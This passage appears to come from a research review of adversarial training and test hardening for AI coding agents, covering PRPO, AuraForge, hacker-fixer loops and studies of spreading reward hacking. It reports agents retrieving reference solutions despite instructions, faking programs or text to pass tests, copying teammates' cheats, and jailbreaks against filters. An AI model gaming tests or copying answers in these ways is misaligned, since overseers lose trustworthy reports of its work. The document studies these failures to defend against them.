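R₁ − R₂ = e₁ − e₂

The difficulty d cancels, but the variance of e now counts twice. If ρ is the share of the variance in rewards that comes from d, the comparison multiplies the variance by 2(1 − ρ), so it reduces noise only if ρ is above one half. Pahwa and colleagues measured ρ at 0.60, which predicts a factor of 0.80, and the measured factor was 0.77.

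The comparison raised balanced accuracy on unseen applications by 2.3 percentage points over a baseline averaged across different tasks, and by 2.4 points over a version in which each attacker competed with its own second attempt. But that version had seen only half as many different tasks for the same number of builds and attacks. When the researchers doubled its budget, the gap shrank to 0.4 points, which could be chance. The advantage of using different attackers therefore seems to come mostly from variety in the training tasks.

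If both attackers fail the gate, both earn zero and neither learns. This happens in at least 9% of cases (0.3²) when the pass rate is 70%, and would happen in at least 56% if the pass rate were 25%. The preliminary training was therefore essential. Without it, only 6% of patches passed the gate, and the final reviewer reached 54.2% on unseen applications, worse than the 59.3% from preliminary training alone.

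### Results on unseen applications

The researchers tested the reviewers on new patches to Grimoire and on patches to four applications not used in training. Grimoire is written in TypeScript, and the other applications are in Go, PHP and Elixir. The test sets contained equal numbers of vulnerable and clean patches. The trained reviewers in this table started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model from 2024.

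| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy, training application | Balanced accuracy, four unseen applications |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 61.4% | 55.9% |
| After supervised training only | 74.0% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, frozen | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| Trained against a frozen attacker | not reported | 60.8% |
| One attacker and one reviewer | 81.0% | 61.4% |
| PRPO | 87.0% | 64.8% |
| PRPO with seven training applications | not reported | 67.6% |

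PRPO raised the reviewer's true-positive rate from 66% to 86% on the application it trained on and lowered its false-positive rate from 34% to 12%, so the improvement did not come simply from flagging more code. The reviewer scored almost as well (85.4%) on Grimoire files it had not trained on, which suggests that it hadn't just memorised the code.

The gain was much smaller on other applications. Given matched pairs of clean and vulnerable patches, the reviewer classified both patches correctly in 41.0% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. At a 10% false-positive rate, it caught 53.0% of the flaws, compared with 42.4% after supervised training alone. At that rate, most alerts would still be false in projects where flaws are rare.

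Some of the reviewer's remaining skill could come from shortcuts. Pahwa and colleagues built a simple classifier that used only features such as a patch's size and how many conditions and security checks it added or removed. It scored 57.9%, a margin over chance more than half as large as the trained reviewer's. The researchers did not test how much the reviewer relied on such features.

The reviewer scored highest on path traversal (68.0%), the family that includes zip slip, and lowest on missing authorization (61.7%), the family closest to the invoice example. When a check is missing, the code has no dangerous operation for the reviewer to recognise. Adding six training applications and five classes of business-logic flaws, such as access to another user's records, raised the score for missing authorization to 69.0%. That gain of 7.3 points is about as large as the average gain from the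 whole contest.

The comparison with Claude Opus 4.8 is less impressive than it looks. Opus 4.8 received written tips from earlier rounds but no training on this kind of patch, and it is older than the Claude Opus 5.5 that Sun and colleagues tested. It also seems to have written some of the flaws in the test, which may have made them harder for it to spot. The small model scored 60.5% with similar tips and no PRPO training, so the larger model's general ability helped little in this test. The result still shows that a model small enough to check every change cheaply can match a much larger one on a narrow task.

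The evidence from real vulnerabilities is limited. On 30 published flaws that had already been patched, the PRPO reviewer detected 19 and the supervised reviewer detected 13, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Finding reported flaws in whole projects

Pahwa and colleagues trained a second reviewer that searches entire projects. They tested it on *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Tencent and several universities. The benchmark covers 184 security advisories published between November 2025 and April 2026 about 23 popular open-source projects. It has 408 entries because many flaws can be reached in more than one way.

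The agent receives the vulnerable project and the advisory's title and description, which indicate roughly what is wrong. It must find the entry point, where an attacker's input comes in, and the critical operation, where the harm happens or a check is missing. It must also list the steps between them. For the invoice endpoint, the entry point would be the function that handles the download request, and the critical operation would be the line that sends the file without checking the owner.

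An advisory counts as found if the agent identifies both locations of at least one entry to within five lines. This is strict, because an agent that understands the flaw but is off by ten lines scores nothing. The agents may read and search files but not run the program. Two people checked each entry independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

Ji and colleagues sorted the entries by the number of steps in the path. Easy ones have up to seven, medium ones have eight, and hard ones have nine or more. They tested three strong open models in three agent frameworks on the hard group. The best combination, DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenHands, found 7 of 31 advisories. The same model found only 3 in Claude Code.

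The second PRPO reviewer started from Qwen3.5-9B, another small open model. During its training, the attacker also earned a reward when the reviewers flagged a flaw but gave the wrong location. Nobody has to label the correct locations by hand, because the execution trace of a successful exploit shows where the request entered the application and which operation did the damage. The table shows how many advisories each version found.

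| Reviewer | Easy (110) | Medium (31) | Hard (31) | All (172) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| After supervised training only | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| One attacker and one reviewer, one application | 12 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| PRPO, one application | 15 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| PRPO, seven applications | 19 | 3 | 1 | 23 |

PRPO more than tripled the number of advisories the agent found, without training on any project in the benchmark. But the agent still found only 23 of 172 (13%), even though it had a description of every flaw. It found almost none of the hard group. Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model from the same family with no special training, found 4 of the 31. Ji and colleagues did not report how their strongest agents did on the easy and medium groups, so it isn't clear whether those agents would beat the PRPO agent overall.

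In separate tests on hard cases, training helped the agent find entry points. When given the critical operation, it named the right file for the entry point in 17 of 43 targets, up from 4 before training. The best agent in the original study named 13. When given the entry point instead, the PRPO agent found the right file for 18 critical operations, while the best earlier agent found 22. The full task requires finding both locations at once, to within a few lines, which helps explain why these gains produced only one additional hard advisory.

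### Collapse and stalled opponents

Contests of this kind often collapse onto a single strategy. If one sort of attack works, the attacker repeats it, the reviewer learns to spot it, and neither has much left to learn. Pahwa and colleagues counted a run as collapsed if, for example, the reviewer accepted more than 95% or fewer than 5% of patches over the last 100 rounds, or if the attacker's patches had become nearly all alike.

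One of twelve PRPO runs collapsed. When the researchers removed both the replacement of weak group members and the reward for diversity, five of twelve collapsed, and balanced accuracy on unseen applications fell by 1.2 points. With so few runs, the collapse rates are rough estimates. The members had started from the same weights, and without replacement and the diversity reward they stayed much more alike. Replacing weak members with plain copies of strong ones worked almost as well as using altered or blended versions.

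A stalled attacker is harder to notice. If the attacker stops improving, the reviewer gets used to its patches and collects more reward, just as it would if it were becoming a better reviewer. Rising reward can therefore be misleading. A reviewer trained against a frozen attacker scored 60.8% on unseen applications, only 1.5 points more than after supervised training, while one trained against an attacker that kept adapting gained 5.5 points.

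The researchers therefore measured progress against fixed opponents. The attacker's success rate against the original reviewer rose from 19% to 37%, and the reviewer's balanced accuracy against the original attacker rose from 62% to 89%. These results show that both sides were improving, which could not be seen from matches between the current versions, where the attacker succeeded about 14% of the time throughout training. The final reviewer also caught 94.2% of the patches that had fooled earlier versions, so it had forgotten little.

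Pahwa and colleagues ran the same contest on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give harmful answers. The final attacker got past a filter trained against a frozen attacker 18.6% of the time, and past PRPO's filter 9.3% of the time. This supports training against an attacker that adapts, although PRPO's filter had an advantage because it had trained against the attacker used in the test.

The code reviewer also scored 62.3% on patches written by an attacker from a separate run. This is a fair test of whether the reviewer had learned only its own opponent's habits, but it is easier than the test Anil and colleagues used, in which the prover kept training against the finished verifier. Pahwa and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the final reviewer, so a developer who could query the reviewer many times might fool it more often than these results suggest. The theoretical guarantee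 for a verifier that commits first also doesn't apply to PRPO, because its attacker and reviewer keep adapting in turn.

### Fixed weaknesses and uncertain labels

PRPO's attacker is given a weakness class and a place in the code where that weakness is known to be possible. It learns only how to make the flaw harder to see and never looks for new kinds of flaws. Neither the training nor the test covers flaws that require several steps, depend on the application's state or build up over several changes. Adding a weakness class requires new exploits.

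A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, also helped find suitable places by proposing candidates, and the researchers kept those for which an exploit worked. For the business-logic flaws in the larger version, it was the only source of candidates, and the researchers kept 78 of its 206 proposals. An open model, Qwen3.5-27B, proposed many of the same places, and training on its proposals reduced balanced accuracy on unseen applications by only 0.6 points. The method therefore doesn't depend on one company's model, though it still needs a capable one.

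A "clean" label, like FALCON's "secure" verdict, means only that the prepared exploits failed. When the researchers checked 60 clean patches by hand, they found two that arguably weakened security, both in ways that no exploit covered. With a sample this small, the true share of such patches could be below 1% or above 10%. The two patches stayed in the training data labeled "clean", so a reviewer that correctly objected to one would have lost reward.

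## AuraForge: attack-based tests as a training signal

AuraForge, a system from October 2026, uses an attacker only once, before training. A model studies a known vulnerability and writes attacks on it, which become a fixed set of tests for code that other models write later. Unlike PRPO, which trained a reviewer, AuraForge produces tests for training the coding agent itself. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) reports that these tests wrongly rejected 2.8% of secure solutions, compared with 16.7% for tests written by the projects' developers.

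The tasks work like those in SusVibes, which some of the same researchers built. SusVibes could only use fixes that came with a developer's security test, but AuraForge writes its own tests, so it can also use fixes without one. The resulting collection, AuraGym, has 679 tasks from 344 projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, covering 177 CWE types.

### From a vulnerability record to tests

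Two agents share the work. The first reads only the public record of the vulnerability, meaning its CVE entry, the advisories and the pages they link to. It can't see the project's code. From this record it writes a security invariant and a list of attack variants, which are different ways of breaking the invariant. If the invoice endpoint had a public record, the result might look like this:

- Invariant: nobody receives the contents of another customer's invoice.
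- Attack surface: the invoice number in the download address.
- Attack variants: a logged-in customer requests someone else's invoice, a visitor who has not logged in requests one, or a customer adds someone else's invoice to a bulk download.
- Observable effect: text from Bob's invoice appears in the response.
- Irrelevant differences: the status code, the wording of any error message, and the page where the attacker ends up.

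The agent must also explain why each statement describes the attack and not a particular defence. It does not list possible defences, because public sources mention few of them and naming one would steer the tests towards it.

The second agent works inside the project, with the vulnerable code in place. It writes tests that carry out every attack variant and check for the observable effect. It can apply and undo the official fix to confirm that its tests fail without the fix and pass with it, but its instructions forbid using the fix to decide what to check.

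### Redirecting or refusing

Wang and colleagues mention unauthorized access as a case with more than one valid defence. Suppose the developers of the invoice application fixed their endpoint by returning a "not found" error, as in the two-line repair at the start. They might have added this test:

```python
def test_other_customer(client):
    log_in(client, "alice")
    reply = client.get("/invoices/1042")
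    assert reply.status_code == 404
```

Now one coding agent refuses Alice's request with a "forbidden" error (status 403), and another redirects her to the list of her own invoices (status 302). Both protect Bob's invoice, and both fail the test. A test of the effect accepts both:

```python
def test_other_customer(client):
    log_in(client, "alice")
    reply = client.get("/invoices/1042", follow_redirects=True)
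    assert b"CANARY_bob" not in reply.data
```

The test follows the redirect because an endpoint that redirected Alice to a public copy of Bob's PDF would be just as insecure as the original. Solutions must also pass the functional tests, which rules out an endpoint that refuses everyone.

### The acceptance rule

Before a set of tests T enters the collection, AuraForge runs it on the old vulnerable version V and the officially fixed version F. Both runs take place in fresh environments that the test-writing agent doesn't control. AuraForge accepts T only if both runs finish without errors in the tests themselves and

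∃ t ∈ T: t fails on V and t passes on F

AuraForge never counts a failed import, a missing dependency, a lost connection or an infrastructure timeout as evidence, just as P2Patch doesn't count inconclusive runs. Some vulnerabilities make a program hang, so tests for them must set their own time limit and report an ordinary failure when the program exceeds it. If the agent can't write tests that meet these conditions, it submits nothing and AuraForge drops the task.

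The rule can't detect tests that are too closely tied to the official fix. The 404 test above would satisfy the rule because it fails on the vulnerable endpoint and passes on the fixed one. Wang and colleagues therefore call the rule necessary but not sufficient, and separately measured how other solutions perform on the tests.

### How often the tests reject secure code

For this measurement, the researchers used tasks that had security tests from both AuraForge and the project's developers. Two models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had already attempted these tasks. The researchers ran both sets of tests on the models' 2,450 usable solutions, all of which worked.

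The two sets agreed on 2,271 solutions, and the researchers took the shared verdict as correct. For each of the other 179, a Claude Opus model wrote its own attack, confirmed that it worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the official fix, and then ran it on the solution. The researchers did not tell the model which tests came from AuraForge. They reread 33 of its rulings and overturned two.

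| Language | Secure solutions | False-positive rate, developers' tests | False-positive rate, AuraForge | True-positive rate, developers' tests | True-positive rate, AuraForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 366 | 12.8% | 2.2% | 96.2% | 98.0% |
| TypeScript | 190 | 21.1% | 3.7% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| JavaScript | 79 | 24.1% | 3.8% | 100% | 99.2% |
| All | 635 | 16.7% | 2.8% | 98.3% | 98.6% |

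AuraForge reduced the false-positive rate by 83.23% and caught about as many flaws. Of the 183 tasks with at least one secure solution, the developers' tests rejected every secure solution on 33, while AuraForge's tests did so on four. A model trained on such tasks would never be rewarded for a correct answer.

The absolute rates are less certain than they appear in the table, because the method can't detect errors that both sets of tests share. Of the 1,815 solutions labeled vulnerable, 1,760 have that label only because both sets rejected them. If 5% of those were secure, the false-positive rates would be 26.8% for the developers' tests and 14.7% for AuraForge. AuraForge would still be better, but by a much smaller factor. The true-positive rates are probably too high, because nobody attacked the 511 solutions that both sets accepted.

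### Why good solutions failed

Most of the false positives from the developers' tests, 68 of 106, came from tests that required some detail of the official fix. For example, markdownify, a Python library that converts HTML to Markdown, used to copy a heading's level from the tag's name, so `<h9999999>` produced about ten million characters. The official fix treats any level above six as six. Four agent solutions treated such tags as ordinary text, which is equally safe, but the developers' test rejected all four because it required `<h10>` to give the same output as `<h6>`. AuraForge's tests checked that the output stayed short.

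*Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) found overly strict security tests in 21 of the 200 tasks in the original SusVibes. One test for the template library Jinja required an error message containing "Spaces are not allowed". An agent's solution blocked spaces along with other dangerous characters, but failed because its error message was worded differently.

Functional tests have the same problem. OpenAI audited tasks that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) revised a newer benchmark of 731 tasks and repaired or removed 141 of them mainly because the tests required something that was not in the instructions.

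AuraForge's focus on effects seems to explain much of its advantage, but not all of it. The researchers classified 87% of its test sets as mainly checking the attack's effect, compared with 48% of the developers'. But on the 82 tasks where both test sets mainly checked the effect, the developers' tests rejected 12.7% of secure solutions, compared with 3.1% for AuraForge's. Even a test that checks the effect can reject a secure solution because of a single fixed value.

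Half of AuraForge's 18 false positives came from limits on time or memory in three denial-of-service tasks. Those tests sometimes failed even the official fix. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), which has models write exploits for web backends in advance, had a similar problem with exploits that exhaust a server's resources. These were often spurious, although a manual audit found only one unsound exploit among 71. Wang and colleagues suggest checking for a refusal or a bound on the work done instead of measuring time or memory.

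### Why vulnerable solutions passed

The developers' tests usually missed a flaw because they tried only one input or one path through the code. Sentry, an error-monitoring service, had a flaw much like the one in the invoice endpoint. When someone logs in through a company's identity provider with the email address of an existing account, Sentry asks them to confirm that the login and the account belong together. The vulnerable version never checked who was confirming. Four agent solutions checked that the user was logged in, but not that they owned the account. All four passed the developers' test, which tried the attack only while logged out, but failed AuraForge's tests, which also tried it from another user's account.

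AuraForge's misses had a different main cause. In 14 of 25, the test could not have detected the flaw, for example because it replaced the vulnerable component with a fake one. Nine of those cases came from a single project that depends on external services. AuraForge also did worse than the developers on path traversal, missing eight of 189 vulnerable solutions to their two.

### Training a small model

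To find out whether the tests are useful for training, Wang and colleagues used them to filter training data. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempted the AuraGym tasks, and the researchers kept only the runs whose code passed both the functional and the security tests. The model produced such a run for 211 tasks when given a general reminder about security, and for 300 when given hints about the specific vulnerability. The researchers then deleted the hints from the recorded prompts and trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to imitate the runs, so that it could learn to write secure code without hints.

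They trained a second copy on runs selected with the developers' tests, then evaluated both copies on SusVibes and 82 new JavaScript and TypeScript tasks. A solution counted as "secure" if it passed both kinds of test.

| Model | SusVibes, functional | SusVibes, secure | New tasks, functional | New tasks, secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B before training | 12.9% | 2.1% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| Trained with developers' tests | 22.0% | 4.8% | 32.9% | 6.1% |
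| Trained with AuraForge's tests | 28.0% | 5.9% | 36.6% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 21.5% | 92.7% | 18.3% |

On average across the two benchmarks, AuraForge's tests raised the functional score by 19.7 percentage points and the secure score by 6.2, compared with 14.9 and 4.4 for the developers' tests.

The two trained models differ in security by two tasks on each benchmark, or four out of 268 in total, which could easily be chance. The model trained with AuraForge's tests also had more tasks to learn from, because only 431 tasks have developers' tests. No version of the experiment compared the two kinds of test on the same tasks, so the gain may come from the quantity of training data rather than the quality of the tests.

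The share of working solutions that were secure was 22% (18 of 82) after training with AuraForge's tests and 21% (14 of 68) after training with the developers' tests, compared with 12% (4 of 34) before training. The four extra secure solutions with AuraForge's tests therefore came almost entirely from getting more code to work. Both kinds of training seem to have made working code somewhat more secure, though the figure before training is based on only four secure solutions.

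Even the better of the two small models is far behind the strongest agents. Haynes (2026) reports in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that Claude Fable 5.1 produced working solutions for 87.2% of SusVibes tasks and secure ones for 37.4%, so 43% of its working solutions were secure.

### Copying the reference solution

These tasks come from public projects that have already published the fix, so an agent that finds the fix can pass every test without solving the task. The US standards agency NIST calls this solution contamination. It would do more damage in training than in a benchmark, because the model would learn to look for existing answers.

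Wang and colleagues examined 5,174 SusVibes runs by 26 combinations of agents and models to see how often agents retrieve the reference solution. The agents could access the projects' history and the internet, but their instructions prohibited them from retrieving the solution. They found and used it anyway in 16% of runs, and one model did so in 40% of its runs. The researchers first flagged suspicious actions with simple rules, then had a model read each flagged run to decide whether the agent had obtained the solution. Most of the copied solutions came from the project's history, but some agents found finished copies of the code elsewhere on the machine.

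Copying can greatly inflate scores. Compagna confirmed copying in 163 of 200 tasks for SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6, and discounting those solutions reduced the agent's security score from 64.0% to 1.5%. On SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one model had copied published solutions in 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes the same behaviour during the training of coding agents.

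Instructions can help if they are explicit enough. After Compagna listed the forbidden methods in detail and warned of an automatic check, copying that the check could detect became negligible. But an agent in training can gain reward by ignoring such instructions, so it is safer to remove the opportunity to copy.

AuraForge gives agents each project without its change history. In early tests, hiding only the changes that contained the solution was not enough, because agents kept exploiting the rest of the history. AuraForge also removes leftover copies of the finished code, blocks downloads while the agent works, and grades the result in a separate, fresh environment. It adds the security tests only during grading and discards any changes the agent made to files that the tests use.

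These measures can't remove what a model remembers from its training, which accounted for most of the cheating that Compagna confirmed in June. To limit such recall in the evaluation, Wang and colleagues built the new JavaScript and TypeScript benchmark mainly from vulnerabilities that developers fixed in 2026.

### Fixed tests or a live attacker

Once fixed tests exist, scoring a solution requires no further model calls, so a training run can include thousands of attempts. Except for tests that depend on timing or memory, they should also give the same result on the same code each time, which allows fair comparisons between models. A live attacker, by contrast, may find a flaw in one run and miss it in the next.

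The drawback is that fixed tests don't adapt to the code. In the experiment by Iranmanesh and colleagues, P2Patch's attacker broke 41 patches, which suggests that relying on a single exploit is risky. AuraForge's tests are broader, though, with an average of 8.6 per task.

A broad set of tests can find some of the flaws that a live attacker would. In the JavaScript library defu, which fills in missing settings, a malicious object could give the result properties that nobody had set, such as administrator rights. One agent kept the vulnerable line and added a check that happened to stop the attack when the malicious object came first. The developers' test covered only that order. AuraForge's 37 tests covered every position, and eight of them failed. But someone has to think of each variation in advance, and a new solution may contain a gap that no earlier version had.

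The closest thing to a direct comparison is *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which concerns ordinary bugs rather than security. It trained a small coding model against a second model that read the code and was rewarded for writing tests that the code failed. The coding model averaged 56.95% on three benchmarks, compared with 56.23% for a model trained on human-written tests. A new coding model trained on a fixed set of tests from the finished test writer scored 56.75%, almost as high as with joint training. When the test writer could not see the code during joint training, the coding model scored only 55.00%. The differences are small, but they suggest that fixed tests can work well if the model that writes them has practised on the kind of code being tested. AuraForge's test writer sees only the old vulnerable code and the official fix.

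PRPO gives stronger evidence for training against a live attacker, since its reviewer gained much more from an attacker that kept adapting than from a frozen one. But a reviewer can learn to recognise a frozen attacker's style, and a coding agent that never sees its tests doesn't have that problem.

AuraForge trained Qwen3.5-4B only to imitate successful runs, so the model could not learn by trial and error what the tests miss. Reinforcement learning would allow this, which makes it the most demanding check on a fixed training signal, but Wang and colleagues leave it for future work.

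## Hacker-fixer loops: attacking the tests themselves

Fixed tests allow reward hacking, such as retrieving the official solution or tampering with an exploit. Several research groups have looked for other shortcuts by having an agent attack the tests. They studied functional tasks, such as repairing a program or making it faster, rather than security. But security tests have some of the same weaknesses, so much of the method applies to them too.

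### Passing without doing the task

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, first measured how common these weaknesses are. They gave three frontier models 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks and told them to pass the tests without solving the tasks. The models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%), even though they could not read the tests. In a follow-up study, some of the same researchers reported success on 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%), apparently from the same attacks, so the share seems to depend on how one counts tasks that appear in several benchmarks.

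Some agents copied answers from unprotected files, and others replaced programs that the tests relied on with fakes. One wrote a required setting as a comment, which had no effect but satisfied a test that searched the file for that text. Many tasks allowed several unrelated shortcuts, so closing one left others open. Iranmanesh and colleagues found similar problems with security patches.

### Hacker, fixer and solver

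Zhong and colleagues therefore built a loop with three agents. (They call the tests and their supporting files the "verifier".)

1. The hacker tries to get a passing score without solving the task. It has three attempts.
2. The fixer studies a successful attack and edits the tests or their environment to block it.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the edits stay. If it fails, the loop discards them and gives the fixer a record of the failure.

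The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or after ten rounds. The hacker can read the tests, although a model under evaluation could not. This access is meant to let a weak hacker find flaws that a stronger one might find without it. Fixers also share repairs to test code used by several tasks.

### The function that the fixer blocked

The solver's importance became clear on KernelBench, where a model must write programs for graphics processors (GPUs) that run faster than a reference version. Its 100 basic tasks all use the same test code. Gemini 3 Flash, a small Google model, served as both hacker and fixer. To save time, the researchers left out the solver and only checked that the reference solution still passed.

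The fixer blocked `load_inline`, a standard function for compiling custom GPU code, along with the real exploits. The task instructions demonstrate this function, but the reference solution doesn't use it, so the check did not detect that it was blocked. The table shows the results for one task. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, carried out the attacks, either with a description of a known exploit or with no hints.

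| Tests | Attacks with a known exploit | Attacks without hints | Honest attempts that pass, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Honest attempts that pass, Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% | 90% |
| Hardened, as the loop left them | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hardened, with two checks relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% | 92% |

The tests in the middle row block every attack, but so would a test that rejects every solution. A hacker and a fixer can end up with such a test without any sign that something is wrong. In round 11, one fixer happened to try a solution that used `load_inline`, saw it fail and narrowed the block. Later rounds brought the broad version back from other tasks. After the loop ended, the researchers showed the fixer an honest solution that failed, and it relaxed the two checks responsible.

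The 0% success rate for attacks is impressive, especially since Claude Opus 4.7's success without hints also fell from 61% to 0%. But the researchers generated the attacks once and scored the same submissions against each version of the tests. A model trained on these tests could learn from each score and might find gaps that these attacks missed.

The results were weaker on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a more varied benchmark, even though a model played the solver there. The success rate fell from 39% to 17% for attacks without hints, and from 50% to 39% for attacks based on published exploits. The pass rate for honest attempts also fell, from 76% to 65%. In one task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation. This stopped agents from faking the result, but it also rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different method. A single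 successful solver can miss this problem because it shows only that one honest solution still passes.

Better tests can't fix every task. For example, one task requires an agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but the result looks the same if the agent only deletes it. Zhong and colleagues estimate that all their hardening runs and evaluations cost about $5,000 in model calls.

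### Weaker models against stronger ones

The follow-up study, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026), dealt with both the remaining exploits and the rejected honest solutions. It first moves the tests into a separate container and copies in only the files that the task asks for, so an agent can no longer tamper with the tests directly. The hacker and fixer then work on the remaining weaknesses for up to 15 rounds.

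Every repair must also pass three checks. A model reviews whether the edit changes what the task requires, earlier honest solutions must still pass, and a new solver must complete the task without seeing the tests. In one task, all 11 earlier solutions passed, but the new solver failed because the fixer had stopped copying a file the solver needed. The fixer restored the file and kept its other changes.

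GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, did the hardening on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. Stronger models then attacked the results. These are Claude Opus 5's success rates per attempt:

| State of the tests | Honest attempts | Attacks without hints | Attacks with known exploits | Attacks by an agent that can read the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| In a separate container | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
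| After the loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

A weaker model can make tests harder for a stronger one to cheat, with little effect on honest solutions. Much of the protection came from the separate container, which doesn't require a hacker. The loop helped most against agents that could read the tests, but those agents still cheated successfully in most attempts. Developers should therefore keep hardened tests secret.

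The researchers chose tasks that Luna could both solve and cheat on, so the starting rates are not typical of the benchmark. On 155 automatically generated training tasks, attacks by Opus 5 without hints fell from 90.1% to 35.1%, which would still leave a model in training many chances to cheat.

Removing all three checks lowered success slightly further for attackers who could read the tests, to 57.5%, but it also lowered honest success to 71.2%. Hiding the tests from the hacker during hardening raised the attackers' success to 91.2%. Repairing only once, after collecting up to 15 attacks, left their success at 83.3%. The single-repair version cost $0.24 per task, compared with $1.45 for the full loop, so some of the loop's advantage may come from the extra computation.

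The loop stops when its own hacker finds no more exploits, but a better hacker may still find some. In one KernelBench task, the loop's weak hacker found nothing more after five repairs, but Opus 5 found a way to distort the speed measurement.

### Checking repairs by running them

Both loops test a repair by running honest solutions. Asking a model whether a new test blocks an exploit takes fewer resources, but an audit shows how unreliable that can be. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, June 2026) reported that 14 of 49 tasks (28.6%) from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified accepted a wrong solution. A later version lowered this to 11 tasks (22.4%) because the "exploits" on the other three turned out to be the official fix.

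The exploit rate depends heavily on the attacking model. The 22.4% rate came from Claude Sonnet 4, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs. Both models saw part of the official fix. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 reached 32.0%. Rajan counted a solution as an exploit if it passed the tests but behaved differently from the official fix on some input. Some of these differences may be harmless, and counting only inputs that the task description mentions gives 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. In R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, between two and four of the 16 tasks with usable results were exploitable.

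Rajan then had a model write tests to block the exploits, and ran each test on the official fix. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the official fix. Some had simple bugs, and one asserted the opposite of the function's documented behavior.

A model judge also read the tests and rated whether each one blocked its exploit. It answered "blocks" 92 times, and running the tests could verify or refute 61 of those verdicts. The judge was right in 31 cases. In 14 others the test rejected the official fix, and in 16 it accepted both the fix and the exploit. Even among tests that had first been run on the official fix, 16 of 42 verdicts were wrong. In the cleanest comparison, the judge rated seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, and execution confirmed one.

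These samples are small and come from two software projects, but the errors are too frequent to dismiss. They also affected the June version of the audit, which relied on the judge and reported nine of 11 tasks as repaired.

Weak tests have let wrong solutions into real training data. Rajan examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests and helped train an open coding agent. On a case the task described, 19.4% behaved differently from the official fix, and a model reviewer classified 6.9% as actual mistakes. No person checked these labels. It is also unclear how much such data harms a model. Rajan cites one experiment on short programming problems in which leaky tests changed the held-out score by only 0.20 points.

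### Cheating that spreads between agents

A loop that searches for cheats also produces working ones, which other agents may copy. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this using programming problems that each included one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The agents had instructions to report any task they could not complete and not to write code to fit the tests. Any agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost certainly cheated.

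Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A single sentence in the instructions, saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, could also start the cheating. Of 68 lone agents who saw that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who saw an empty record and no such sentence.

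A model reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a rejected cheat still cheated. The record still showed them code that passed the faulty test, which no honest solution could pass. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the cheat had been accepted than afterwards, when 82% of agents still cheated.

Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found a different ranking among slightly older models. After seeing code from a model that had learned to cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 used the main cheat in 52% to 85% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 used it in under 1%. Results differ between models, so a developer would have to test the particular model and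 setup.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating grows as agents learn from each other's passing submissions. Let x be the share of those submissions that are cheats. If x is small, then after one more step it is about R · x, where

R = kθ / u

Here k is the number of earlier submissions each agent sees, θ is the chance that the agent cheats successfully when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u is its chance of passing when none are. In an invented example with k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is about 0.6 if agents pass honestly 80% of the time, and cheating dies out. If they pass honestly 25% of the time, R is 2 and cheating spreads. Cheating spreads more easily on hard tasks because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats. Secure coding may be one of these tasks, since most agents produce code that is both working and secure on only a minority of benchmark tasks.

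Vaid's 94% is not an estimate for ordinary work, where an honest solution can usually pass. The experiments had no security attackers, but they are still a good reason not to let all roles share one transcript. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

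In a hacker-fixer loop, the solver should not see the hacker's work, because if it copied a cheat, its success would no longer be evidence that honest solutions pass. Zeng and colleagues give their new solver only the original task. In FALCON and P2Patch, the coding agent has to see exploits to repair its code, but those exploits attack the program and don't show how to fool the tests.

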